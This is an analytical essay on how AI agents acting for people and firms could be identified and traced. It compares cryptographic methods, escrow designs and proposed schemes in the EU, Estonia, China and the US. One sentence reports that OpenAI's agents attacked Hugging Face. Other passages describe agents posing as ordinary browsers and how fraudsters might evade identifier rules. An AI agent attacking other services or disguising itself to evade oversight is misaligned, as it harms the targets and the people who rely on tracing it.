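Sometimes a shop needs to know something about a customer, such as whether she is over 18. Selective disclosure lets her agent reveal that fact from a credential and hide the rest. In a common version, the issuer adds a long random number to each fact, hashes the two together and signs the list of hashes. The agent sends the shop the signed list, the statement "over 18" and its random number. The shop recomputes that hash and looks for it on the list. Without the random numbers, the shop could discover her date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and checking which hash was on the list.

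The credential's signature stays the same each time the agent shows it, so two shops can match it. Wallets can prevent this by holding a batch of separately signed copies and showing each one only once, but an issuer that sees a shop's records can still recognise its own signatures. A court or a dishonest issuer can use this to find the customer. He et al. point out that EU law forbids issuers to track people in this way without permission, but the EU wallet's technical formats still make it possible. They have a reason to criticise the wallet because they propose a rival design, but Porcelli, who builds on the wallet, describes the same weakness.

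A zero-knowledge proof lets the agent prove that it holds a valid credential without showing it, which removes the repeated signature. As an example with small numbers, suppose the agent's secret is 6 and its public number is 8, the remainder after dividing 5⁶ by 23.

1. The agent picks a random number, 3, and sends the shop the remainder after dividing 5³ by 23, which is 10.
2. The shop replies with a random challenge, 2.
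3. The agent answers with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
4. The shop divides 5¹⁵ by 23, then 10 × 8². Both leave a remainder of 19, so it accepts the proof.

The shop never sees the 6, and an agent without it could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Real systems use enormous numbers, so nobody can work back from the public number to the secret. Proofs about credentials are more complicated because they also have to hide the public number, which would otherwise identify the agent.

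Such proofs have become fast. Porcelli describes a system called Longfellow that takes less than a second on a phone to prove that someone holds a signed, unexpired and unrevoked credential. Longfellow isn't quite ready for this use. Its published version reveals at least one fact about the holder, and the EU's reference wallet app doesn't enable Longfellow.

Lin and colleagues describe how zero-knowledge proofs could be used in customer checks. An approved institution verifies a person once, and the person can later prove that they aren't under sanctions without giving their name. A shop might accept this, but a bank would find it harder because sanctions lists change and somebody often has to judge whether a similar name belongs to the same person. Lin and colleagues' own scheme publishes the link between each agent and its user's blockchain account, so anyone could apparently list all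 of a user's agents, though not find the user's name.

If a proof hides everything about a customer, the shop has no record that a supervisor or a court could use to identify her. The shop also can't ban her agent, or tell whether a thousand visiting agents belong to a thousand people or to one.

### Anonymous tokens with a limit on use

A limited supply of anonymous tokens deals with the last of these problems. It relies on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s for digital cash. Making one is like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

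In an example with tiny numbers, an issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. The agent chooses a token, 5, and a disguise, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, which is also 7. The issuer raises this to its secret power, 7, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The agent removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2, which gives 14. Anyone can check that 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, so 14 is a valid signature on the token. The issuer saw only the remainders 7 and 28, so it can't recognise the token or the signature later.

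Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes using such tokens to show websites that each visitor is a person or an agent acting for one. The person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a state identity, and the issuer blindly signs a fixed number of tokens for a set period. The person's browser or agent then spends one token per session at each site. If a site accepts tokens from three issuers and each issues 20 per person a month, one person can appear there as at most 60 visitors a month.

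That limit holds only if the issuers are honest and each person has only one pseudonym with each issuer. Today's wallets don't enforce the one-pseudonym rule. People can also sell their tokens, and the website can't tell a sold token from one that a person gave to their own agent.

The website learns that a listed issuer signed the token, and it still sees the visitor's network address. The issuer learns when each pseudonym collected tokens. If the website and the issuer pool their records, they can only compare times. A state that runs an issuer can find out who collects tokens but not where they use them. A court cannot trace a token to a person, so the method is unsuitable for payments that someone may need to trace.

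Tokens are much better suited to browsing. If the director's agent compares five divorce lawyers, the lawyers may want to keep large numbers of bots off their websites, but they don't need to recognise her. Porcelli's proposed design is for web visits and still depends on the EU wallets, which member states must provide by the end of December 2026. An agent could also disclose that it is an agent, as South recommends, without revealing whose it is.

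### Escrow with one or several key holders

A payment must be traceable to a person. In identity escrow, a third party holds the person's real identity and releases it only under set conditions. In the simplest form, the deployer or a bank holds the name and releases it when a court orders it to. The merchant sees only a code, and a supervisor can ask the holder to match codes. This is inexpensive because such companies usually hold the name already, but one corrupt employee or successful hack can expose everybody.

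Several organisations can share the power instead. Suppose the key that unlocks the director's name is the number 7. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7, and three organisations each get one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One organisation alone learns nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from its point to any possible key on the axis. Better designs let the organisations unlock a name together without ever assembling the key.

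The rule can require any number of the three holders. If each is available 95% of the time, a trace that needs all three will work about 86% of the time. One that needs any two will work about 99% of the time, but two corrupt holders can then unlock any name. The holders also have to replace and recover their keys for years without losing them. He and colleagues add that a state would in practice appoint the holders, though a law could give one share to a court and another to a consumer group.

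### How China's split works

He and colleagues describe a system that divides records between two agencies instead of dividing a key. China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also runs a national service that verifies people's identities online. The State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, holds the records about agents. If the director lived in China, she would bind her agent like this:

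1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the police service for an identity check that includes a face scan.
2. The police service confirms to the Center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number. The Center gets the same number for her every time, but any other organisation would get a different one.
3. The Center gives her a digital identifier without learning her name.
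4. She installs the Center's software on her own device. Her agent creates a pair of keys, and the Center registers the public one.
5. The Center issues a signed credential showing that the agent belongs to a verified person. It contains neither her name nor the reference number.
6. China's internet registry gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

The agent then uses this credential to produce the proofs that services check and keep. The process for companies is similar, but a register of organisations replaces the police service in the first two steps.

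To trace an action to a person, an authority takes the stored proof, which shows which agent acted, and orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number. It then orders the police service to match that number to a name. Only the authority learns both the agent and the name, because the Center never learns the name and the police service never learns which agent was involved.

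Keeping these records separate protects people better than a single database would. The Center's records list agents and the police service's list names, so a hacker who steals only one set can't use it to match agents to people. Shops have no names to leak unless the customer gave one. An improper trace also requires two requests, each of which may leave a record.

He et al. concede that the barrier to linking an agent to a person is institutional. No technical control blocks an improper request, and the same state can compel both agencies. Each agency may keep its own log, but no oversight body can combine the logs to check whole traces, and the authorities don't tell people that they have been traced. The reference number also lets the State Information Center group all of a person's agents into one profile, and one more disclosure would attach a name to it. A separate number for each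 agent would prevent this grouping but make it harder to cut off all of a person's agents at once.

The separation may be even weaker in a criminal case. The ministry that holds the names also runs the police, so an investigator might need only the reference number from outside the ministry. He et al. treat the tracing authority as separate from both agencies, but they include law enforcement among the bodies that may trace.

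The account comes from insiders. The first author founded and runs a company that co-developed the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and the other authors work for institutions that take part. The authors are unusually open about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders can't test it or confirm that it works as described.

They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. No report of a launch appears to be public as of early December, but it may still have happened. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, opened a different agent-identity network on a trial basis, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that China had already published standards for connecting agents in June.

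In November, eleven Chinese government departments issued rules on digital identity (reproduced in 中国网, *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知*, 2026). Registration is voluntary, the police ministry verifies individuals, and the rules encourage using these identities for AI agents. The rules show that the government supports the general approach behind the system that He and colleagues describe, though they don't name that system.

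### Choosing between user control, state escrow and shared keys

He and colleagues compare three designs. Under user control, people hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, as with the EU wallet. Under state escrow, the state can trace an agent without the user's cooperation. With shared cryptographic keys, no one can trace an agent unless enough key holders take part.

The first question in their test is whether companies or the state poses the greater threat to the people behind the agents. They favour state escrow if companies do, and user control if the state does. This choice can change depending on how serious the legal consequences of the agents' actions are and whether courts really restrain the authority that traces people. They advise against using escrow at all unless someone can show that courts do restrain that authority.

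The last condition is the most valuable because it can rule a system out. He and colleagues apply the test to China but leave the question of whether China passes to a separate legal analysis, so their paper isn't evidence that the system is appropriate there.

The rest of the test is less convincing. Its opening question never leads to shared keys, even though He and colleagues admit that shared keys resist abuse best. They didn't use them because that would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, but that reason doesn't apply to a country building a new one.

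Fear of companies is also a weak argument for state escrow, since pairwise codes and anonymous tokens hide names from shops without a state database of agents. Escrow adds a trace that works when the user refuses to help, which user control alone doesn't provide. Ramil and colleagues, for example, favour identifiers that an agent derives from its own key, because no central registrar could keep up with software that people copy and retire so quickly. But a fraudster can create as many of these as he likes, so somebody still has to connect them to a person.

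People in one country also face different threats. A shopper may worry mostly about advertisers and a journalist about the police, yet a national system gives both the same protection. An election can also change who can be trusted with the records, which remain afterward. It would be more useful to ask first whether an action needs a trace, and then who could abuse the trace. Browsing usually wouldn't need one. For payments, shared keys or separate private holders are worth considering before a state database.

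### The objection to built-in government access

Security experts have opposed systems that give governments exceptional access to encrypted communications since the 1990s. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of the key needed to decrypt them. The split didn't satisfy critics, partly because both agencies belonged to the same government, and the plan failed within a few years. Groups of leading cryptographers argued more broadly against such systems in 1997 and 2015.

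He and colleagues respond to three of their arguments. The first is that a store of keys or names attracts attackers. They reply that their system has no single store, and that half of the records is useless without the other half. This is a fair answer to ordinary theft, but attackers would not have to steal both databases. They could break into the office that receives trace results, or use the access system itself. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the lawful-interception software in Vodafone Greece's network to tap the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister.

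The second argument is that special access makes a system more complicated and therefore easier to break. He and colleagues claim only a partial answer, that their split adds no new cryptography. The third argument is that once one government has such access, others will demand it and officials will find new uses for it. He and colleagues accept that no technical design answers this argument.

Their general reply is that a society already has to trace fraud and broken contracts, so it should concentrate on limiting the power to trace them. This is persuasive for payments because banks know their customers, courts can demand the names, and an agent escrow would add little to what the state can already find out. It is much less so for an agent that reads news or asks about a medical condition, because no bank holds a record of that.

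### What the bank must know and the merchant need not

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, expects countries to forbid anonymous bank accounts. A bank therefore has to verify the director's identity, screen her name against sanctions lists and keep records, whatever code her agent carries. A zero-knowledge proof that "some approved institution has checked this person" can't replace these steps at the bank that holds her account.

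The bookshop has no such duty when it sells her an e-book. Visa and Mastercard addressed this in the 1990s with a protocol called Secure Electronic Transaction, which hid the card number from the shop and the order from the bank. It never caught on, partly because customers had to install software and manage certificates. An agent could do that for them. A modern version might work like this:

1. The agent writes one message for the bookshop, with the title and price, and another for the bank, with the code home-2:33871, the shop's name and the price.
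2. It encrypts the second message so that only the bank can read it.
3. It computes a hash of each message and signs the two hashes together, using a key that it shows only to this bookshop and that the bank can connect to her.
4. The bookshop reads the order and forwards the encrypted message.
5. The bank checks the signature, the customer and her limits, then tells the bookshop that it will pay.

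The bank doesn't see the book's title, and the bookshop doesn't see the buyer's name or her agent's permanent code. If they later disagree, the joint signature shows which payment belonged to which order. A court can get the buyer's name from the bank, and a supervisor can ask banks to compare the permanent codes.

This protection ends when the customer gives her name for another reason. A shop that delivers a parcel needs an address, and a pharmacy needs the patient's name on a prescription. A bank transfer often includes the sender's name. The small firm's suppliers normally need its name for a contract and an invoice. Hiding the buyer's identity from the merchant is therefore most useful for consumers who buy digital goods or pay by card in person.

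### The techniques compared

The customer's own bank knows her name in every row below, because the law requires it to. The other columns apply if she hasn't logged in or given an address.

| Technique | What a merchant can learn | What a supervisor can match | What a court can get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived codes | Which visits on one day belong together | Little without the deployer | The name, while the deployer keeps its table | Bad agents lose their record |
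| Pairwise pseudonyms | All visits to that merchant | Reports from different banks, if the deployer translates the codes | The name, from the deployer | The deployer can link everything |
| Selective disclosure | The chosen facts, and a signature it may recognise | Repeated signatures | The name, if the issuer kept records | Needs single-use copies to prevent tracking |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only the proven fact | Nothing | Nothing from the proof | No bans or counting |
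| Tokens with a usage limit | That a listed issuer vouched for someone | Nothing | Nothing from the token | People can sell tokens |
| Escrow with one holder | A code | What the holder agrees or has to match | The name, with one order | One insider or hack can expose everyone |
| Escrow with several holders | A code | Little without the holders | The name, if enough holders cooperate | Slow to run, and lost keys can block traces |

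Two of these designs can be applied to the hypothetical $48,000 payment. In the first, each organisation sees a pairwise code, every agent has its own key, and banks and deployers keep the names. The second is China's split. Both versions of the example assume that the firm and the fraudulent supplier use agents in the same country.

| Question | Pairwise codes, with names at banks and deployers | China's split |
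|---|---|---|
| What does the supplier learn? | The firm's name from the order, and a code that no other company sees | The firm's name from the order, and the agent's permanent address |
| Which agent sent the money? | The payment agent | Perhaps only the purchasing agent's family, if the payment agent shares its key |
| Did the same agent appear at other banks? | The deployer has to translate the codes | Banks can compare the addresses |
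| Who runs the supplier's agent? | A court orders the supplier's deployer to name its customer | An authority orders the State Information Center to release a reference, then a second agency to resolve it |
| Who could abuse the trace? | The deployer's staff, or someone who hacks it | Officials who can obtain both halves |

In either case, the firm's lawyers would probably start with the supplier's bank, which already has a verified name for the account that received the $48,000. If that name belongs to a student who rented out the account, the lawyers have a second lead in the agent. If the supplier's deployer is dishonest or doesn't exist, the first design would fail, but China's could still produce a name because the state verified the person directly. When both parties use regulated banks and reputable deployers, though, the first design gives a court most of the same information without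 a national record of which agents belong to whom.

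## Who should be required to carry an identifier

Identifiers, even ones that protect users' privacy, help a bank only if agents carry them. Deployers could adopt identifiers by choice, services could refuse or slow down agents without them, or the law could make them compulsory. Each approach serves different interests, and so far companies have done more than lawmakers.

### Why a deployer might volunteer

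A deployer that identifies its agents can expect websites to block them less often. But it also has to keep records and answer complaints, and it becomes easier to blame when something goes wrong. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as the next firm that a faulty agent would have harmed. Early adopters gain least, because few services recognise their identifiers yet.

Fraudsters won't volunteer to carry identifiers, so a bank might want to treat a missing one as a warning. The strength of that warning depends on how many honest agents carry identifiers. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is fraudulent and no fraudulent agent has an identifier. If 20% of honest agents carry one, about 1 in 800 of the agents without one is fraudulent, which is only slightly above the overall rate. If 99% of honest agents carry one, the figure is about 1 in 11. Refusing agents without identifiers therefore makes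 little sense at first, but becomes much more reasonable as more honest agents adopt them.

### How HTTPS spread

The web went through something similar with HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but at the end of 2015 only about 40% of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted. By early 2020 about 80% were, although no general law required encryption.

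Two things had changed. In late 2015 a non-profit project called Let's Encrypt began issuing the necessary certificates for free, with software that automated most of the work. Browser makers then made it embarrassing for a website not to have one. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Google wanted people to trust the web because it earns its money there, and website owners didn't want the label to frighten their customers.

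For agent identifiers, the obvious lesson is to make codes free and automatic before penalising anyone who lacks them, and to start with payments.

However, a free certificate shows only that a website controls its own address. Companies could pay for one that confirmed their legal name, and browsers used to display that name prominently. Few users noticed, so Chrome and Firefox stopped doing it in 2019. Meanwhile, most phishing sites had ordinary certificates. Incentives spread the free certificates, which exposed nobody, but not the kind a bank tracing $48,000 would need, which named a responsible company.

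HTTPS also protected the privacy of people who visited websites, so they had no reason to resist it. Users may have good reasons to resist agent identifiers, which can reduce their privacy.

### Conditions set by services

A service can slow an unidentified agent's access instead of refusing it or admitting it without limits. Chan and colleagues preferred this option, which is a mild burden on honest users but can delay fraud considerably. If a shop limits unidentified agents to one request every ten seconds, an agent that makes 40 requests to compare office chairs needs less than seven minutes, while a fraudster who wants to test 100,000 stolen card numbers needs more than eleven days. But a fraudster who spreads the work over 1,000 internet addresses that the shop can't link to each other needs only about 17 minutes, so slower access is a weak defence against well-equipped criminals.

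Banks have a better option because they can delay payments. A bank could hold an unidentified agent's first payment to a new supplier for a day, no matter how many addresses the agent uses.

Card networks can go further by changing who pays for fraud. Under a rule the main US networks introduced in October 2015, losses from counterfeit cards generally fell on the shop or the card issuer, whichever hadn't adopted chip cards. Shops could keep their old terminals, but doing so became expensive. Counterfeit fraud fell sharply at shops that upgraded, while criminals turned increasingly to online purchases, where the chip didn't help. A similar rule could make shops bear the loss on orders they accept from agents without a code. That would probably spread identifiers faster than appeals to good behaviour, though a small shop might respond by turning all agents away.

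Services have reasons to refuse agents besides preventing fraud. A shop that sells advertising loses money when an agent ignores the advertisements, and a platform with its own shopping agent gains when rival agents can't use the platform. Either can describe a refusal as a security measure. Identifiers make such refusals easier to target, because a platform can block one competitor's agents by name.

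### Court cases on agents that don't identify themselves

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

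In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge in California found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet had entered Amazon customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

In a related case in 2016, the same appeals court had ruled against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's Facebook data with their consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that continuing broke the main US anti-hacking law, because the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

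Both cases concerned a website's right to decide who may enter its customers' accounts, and neither created a general duty for agents to identify themselves. But that right gives a service's conditions considerable legal force. If the small firm's bank requires agents to carry a code and tells a deployer to stop logging in without one, the deployer takes a serious legal risk by continuing. A bank that has never stated a policy would have a weaker case.

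Disclosure laws mostly protect people. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots only when they are used to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their votes. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An agent that submits a payment form to a bank's computer isn't dealing with a person, so these rules do little to help the bank.

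### Three government schemes

Governments can require what companies won't volunteer, but none of the three main schemes would make every agent carry a code. This was their status in early December 2026:

| | Estonia's agent code | China's standards and identity rules | US AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Individuals, with one agent each at first | People and organisations that want an identity for an agent | Companies that provide consumer agents, and people who run their own |
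| What is stored | A code linked to a person, in a shared register | In the national platform, agent records at one agency and names at another | The provider's registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Who can look it up | Authorities, to see whom an agent acts for | Services can check the agent; an authority can trace the name | Platforms would need to check an agent's registration |
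| Is it compulsory? | No | No; the standards are guidance and registration is voluntary | Only for agents that use the access the bill creates |
| Status | The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November; parliament has to pass it | Standards published in June, identity rules issued in November | Introduced on 21 July; in a Senate committee at last report |

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan was originally much broader. In June, the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) described a system for agents that act for people, companies and organisations. The system would let owners give an agent limited powers, such as permission to view data or to prepare payments up to a certain amount.

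AI agents need their own identifiers. Estonia's 1.3 million residents use digital identities to sign documents and see doctors, but only humans can have one. An agent can't legally sign or authenticate anything, so it has to use a person's full credentials, according to The Next Web's *Estonia wants to give every AI agent its own ID number*. An agent that only needs to book an appointment may then be able to sign a contract as well.

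The government has since narrowed the plan to one agent per individual and left companies out for now. It wants to see how this works before deciding on further steps, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Economy minister Liina Vahtras gives the example of an agent that finds a cheap flight, selects a seat and pays with its user's credit card details. She argues that handing over those details creates a security risk, so the state should regulate such agents. She also says the codes will help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but won't give agents identities of their own. That is more modest than the official digital identities the prime minister announced in June.

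Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections to the draft, calling it incomplete and contradictory and warning that it could be dangerous if adopted as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. He said agents would have to prove who they are and sign documents as securely as people do with a national ID card. If people gave broad authority to agents with weaker security, he argued, the country's overall security could fall.

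Ansper is right about authentication. If the code is only a number in a register, a fraudster can copy the finance director's code and attach it to another agent. A shop that checked the register would then find that the code belongs to a real person, and might trust the agent more than it would have without the scheme.

The minister's flight example also supports a different remedy, a card token that works only at the airline. A registered agent can still lose or misuse a card number, but such a token limits the damage whether or not the agent is registered. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* describes a related argument from an Estonian working group, that an agent's limits should be placed in the systems that receive its actions. For a payment, the bank itself would enforce the $5,000 limit.

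The Estonian government allowed only 12 days for consultation, the business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti reported in October, and practitioners, public bodies and lawyers all raised objections. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. The cabinet still backed a bill to amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The newspaper reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

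Restricting a trial to one agent per person is sensible because it limits the harm a mistake could do. But it leaves out the small firm in the invented case. Because the finance director could register only one agent, the code would show little more than that some agent was acting for her. The bank could use it to answer two of its nine questions, whether an agent sent the instruction and which customer it acts for, but would need other systems to answer the rest.

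### China's standards and codes

China has more parts in place, including October's trial network and November's digital-identity rules, but they don't form a single compulsory scheme. Its national standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, came out in June. China uses the prefix GB for mandatory national standards and GB/Z for guidance. A company can therefore issue codes in the standard format, but the standard doesn't require anyone to carry one.

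Registration under the November rules is voluntary too. A voluntary code can still become hard to avoid if banks or large platforms start to ask for it, and a government can encourage them to ask without passing a law. A Chinese user's freedom to refuse will therefore depend mostly on how many services work without a code.

### The American bill

Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft as a consumer-protection measure meant to increase competition. The draft's main purpose is to stop large platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own, and agents would have to be registered to get that access.

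Under the June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), users of a platform with more than 50 million US customers could appoint an agent to shop, post or manage their settings for them. The platform would have to give such agents access on fair terms, but in return each agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC. A platform could refuse an agent if its provider hadn't registered, if it repeatedly helped with fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. The introduced bill may have changed these details.

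This approach combines a legal duty with a condition set by services. It also addresses the conflict of interest in the Amazon case, because a platform could require identification but couldn't use it as an excuse to exclude a rival. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* adds that the list could help people establish human ownership of an agent.

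For tracing a payment, however, the draft has several gaps:

- It registers providers, not individual agents. The standards agency NIST would have to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity, so a code for each instance might come later.
- A provider could register by vouching for itself, and the FTC or a certification body would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. If agents can operate in the meantime, a fraudster could finish and disappear before anyone checked.
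- Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they did, but a user could tell an agent to delete them. That protects honest users' privacy, and it also lets a criminal user destroy the evidence.
- Few banks have 50 million customers, so the small firm's bank would probably fall outside the rules.

The draft does address chains of agents. An agent couldn't pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first. If a similar rule applied to the small firm, its purchasing agent couldn't bring in another company's payment agent unless the firm had specifically approved it.

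Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out two larger omissions. The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. It also doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and act as the user. The bill relies on agents using a separate access route, but an agent with its user's password can still log in as the user.

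The bill's future is doubtful. It was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm described it, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Warner or someone else would then have to reintroduce it.

Inside the US government, the motive is security more than competition. In August, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the government had no such system across its agencies, and that Cossa's office planned to start testing tools in the autumn. The system would cover agents that handle the government's own data. It would not require private agents to carry an identifier, although government purchasing can make a technical standard common.

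### Whether to exempt personal agents

There is a serious argument for requiring identifiers only from agents that act for businesses and governments. A personal agent may hold information about its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. If an official body had to check each agent before giving it an identifier, that body would need to know what information the agent held and what its user had asked it to do. Governments would probably want to run or control such a body.

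Independent courts could restrain that power, but most people live in countries without them and would be surveilled without that protection. By strict measures, only about a tenth of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. The proposed alternative is to treat institutions and individuals differently, much as governments inspect restaurants but not home kitchens. Companies' agents would have to prove their identity. Personal agents would show at most a user name and perhaps the model version, and a court could order the release of more if someone committed a crime.

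Part of this argument applies only if the issuer also certifies agents as safe, which requires knowing a lot about them. An issuer that only assigns codes, as with Chan and colleagues' basic identifier, doesn't need to read any conversations. The political part of the argument is stronger, because even a code without a name lets a government collect an agent's activity in one place and look for the name later.

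Fraud makes it difficult to exempt personal agents. Suppose a man uses his home agent to send 3,000 small firms fake invoices for $1,900 each. If 1% of them pay, he makes $57,000. His agent is personal by any ordinary definition, since he has no company and runs it for himself. If personal agents are exempt, every fraudster has a reason to claim the exemption, and a website can't check the claim without asking for some proof of identity. Honest users will also mix personal and work use. The finance director might ask home-2:33871 to look over a work invoice one evening, and a freelance designer may use one agent for everything.

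The exemption would do less harm with payments than with messages. Investigators could still start with the bank account that received the money, even if it led only to a student who had rented it out. The fake invoices would be harder to catch. If all 3,000 messages carried the same code, an e-mail provider might notice the pattern before the 30 firms paid. Without the code, each message might look like a request for payment from a different small business.

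The exemption would be better based on what an agent does than on who owns it. An agent that reads the news or compares divorce lawyers would need no identifier, even if it belonged to a company. An agent that moves money would carry one that only the banks involved could read. Agents that contact strangers could need an identifier only above a certain volume, as India requires people to register their own trading programs only above ten orders a second.

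People would split their messages to stay under such a limit, as they do with payments. With a limit of 200 messages a day, the man with the fake invoices could use 15 agents, or one agent for 15 days. A rule of one registered agent per person, like Estonia's, would make it harder to use 15 agents because he would need 14 other people to lend him their names, but he could still use one agent for 15 days.

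None of this protects people whose governments ignore such limits, and a law in another country can't protect them either. The choice of technical standard does affect them, because standards are used across borders and companies tend to build one version of a product for everyone. A standard that requires a permanent code on every request would give every government the opportunity to track people. If the standard instead works with pairwise codes and leaves out the user's name, a government that wanted to track people would have to build the rest of the system itself, visibly and at its own expense.

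### Agents outside any scheme

Schemes that rely on deployers don't cover agents that people run at home on open-weight models, whose developers have published the numbers the models learned in training. These people can also remove any software that attaches an identifier.

Warner's draft treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so they would have to register with the FTC before using the new access. An honest hobbyist might register, but the FTC has no practical way to find someone who doesn't, and that person's agent can still use its owner's password.

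For payments, the bank can issue the code itself. The finance director would log in, confirm that she wanted to connect a self-hosted agent, and receive a code tied to that agent's key. The bank has already verified her identity, and it can set a low limit because no company is responsible for the software. The bank wouldn't know whether the program was any good, but it could tell the agent's payments from her own and stop them without closing her account.

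The easiest way to evade an identifier scheme is to make the agent look like a person. An agent that runs in its user's browser shares the user's password and internet address. Kang and colleagues could distinguish six agent products by their behaviour, but someone who writes their own agent can change its timing and mouse movements. A site that blocks whatever looks automated will also block some people, including those who use screen readers or unusual browsers.

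A bank can require proof that an agent can't easily supply. EU rules already require two kinds of proof for many online payments, such as a password and a fingerprint on a phone. If the firm's finance director has to approve the $48,000 with her fingerprint, an agent logged in as her still can't send the money alone. It then matters less that the bank can't tell the agent from the director, because she has approved that payment. Some people will automate this step too, for instance by letting the agent read codes sent by text message, so the bank should prefer methods that tie the approval to a physical device.

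Cloud companies are another possible point of control. A fraudster running thousands of agents at once will usually need to rent computers or pay for access to a hosted model. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers and the training of large AI models, but verified customer records would also give investigators a lead when an agent has no deployer.

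Requiring cloud companies to attach identifiers would be unreasonable. They rent out machines and often can't tell whether a machine is running an agent, a website or a weather model, and finding out would mean inspecting their customers' private work. They could more realistically be required to know who is paying, answer emergency reports, and preserve records when an investigator asks. Even these rules would miss people who use stolen cloud accounts, rent from companies in countries without such rules, or have a good enough computer at home.

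### The risk to small developers

A small developer can sign an agent's requests for almost nothing, since free software can create the keys and a web address costs a few dollars a year. But having to get approval from each platform could shut small developers out. Suppose a student builds a shopping agent with 200 users, and 30 platforms each require ten hours of paperwork before they admit it. The student would have to do 300 hours of work for those 200 users, while a large company could spread the same hours over millions.

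Unlike a separate list at each company, Warner's approach would cut most of that work by requiring every platform to accept a single registration. The June draft also includes some protection against unfair refusals. A platform that turned an agent away on security grounds would have to explain why, give the provider time to fix the problem (tentatively 14 days) and report the refusal to the FTC, where the provider could appeal. But the draft also counts each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine. The maximum penalty was about $53,000 per violation in 2025, so a serious mistake that affected all 200 users could in theory cost the student more than $10 million. The FTC would probably never demand that much, but the possibility could stop a cautious person from registering.

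An exemption for small developers would avoid this, but it would probably attract fraudsters, who go wherever the rules are weakest. US regulators had a similar problem with phone companies. After a 2019 law, they required phone companies to verify caller ID numbers with digital signatures, but gave small companies two extra years to comply. They then found that some of those small companies were originating a disproportionate share of illegal automated calls, and shortened the extension for many of them.

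Limiting what an unapproved agent may do is safer than exempting it. Until they had built up a track record, a new developer's agents could browse freely and make purchases up to perhaps $100, but a person would have to confirm anything larger. A student could start work the same afternoon, and the limits would reduce how much a fraudster who registered under a new name could steal.
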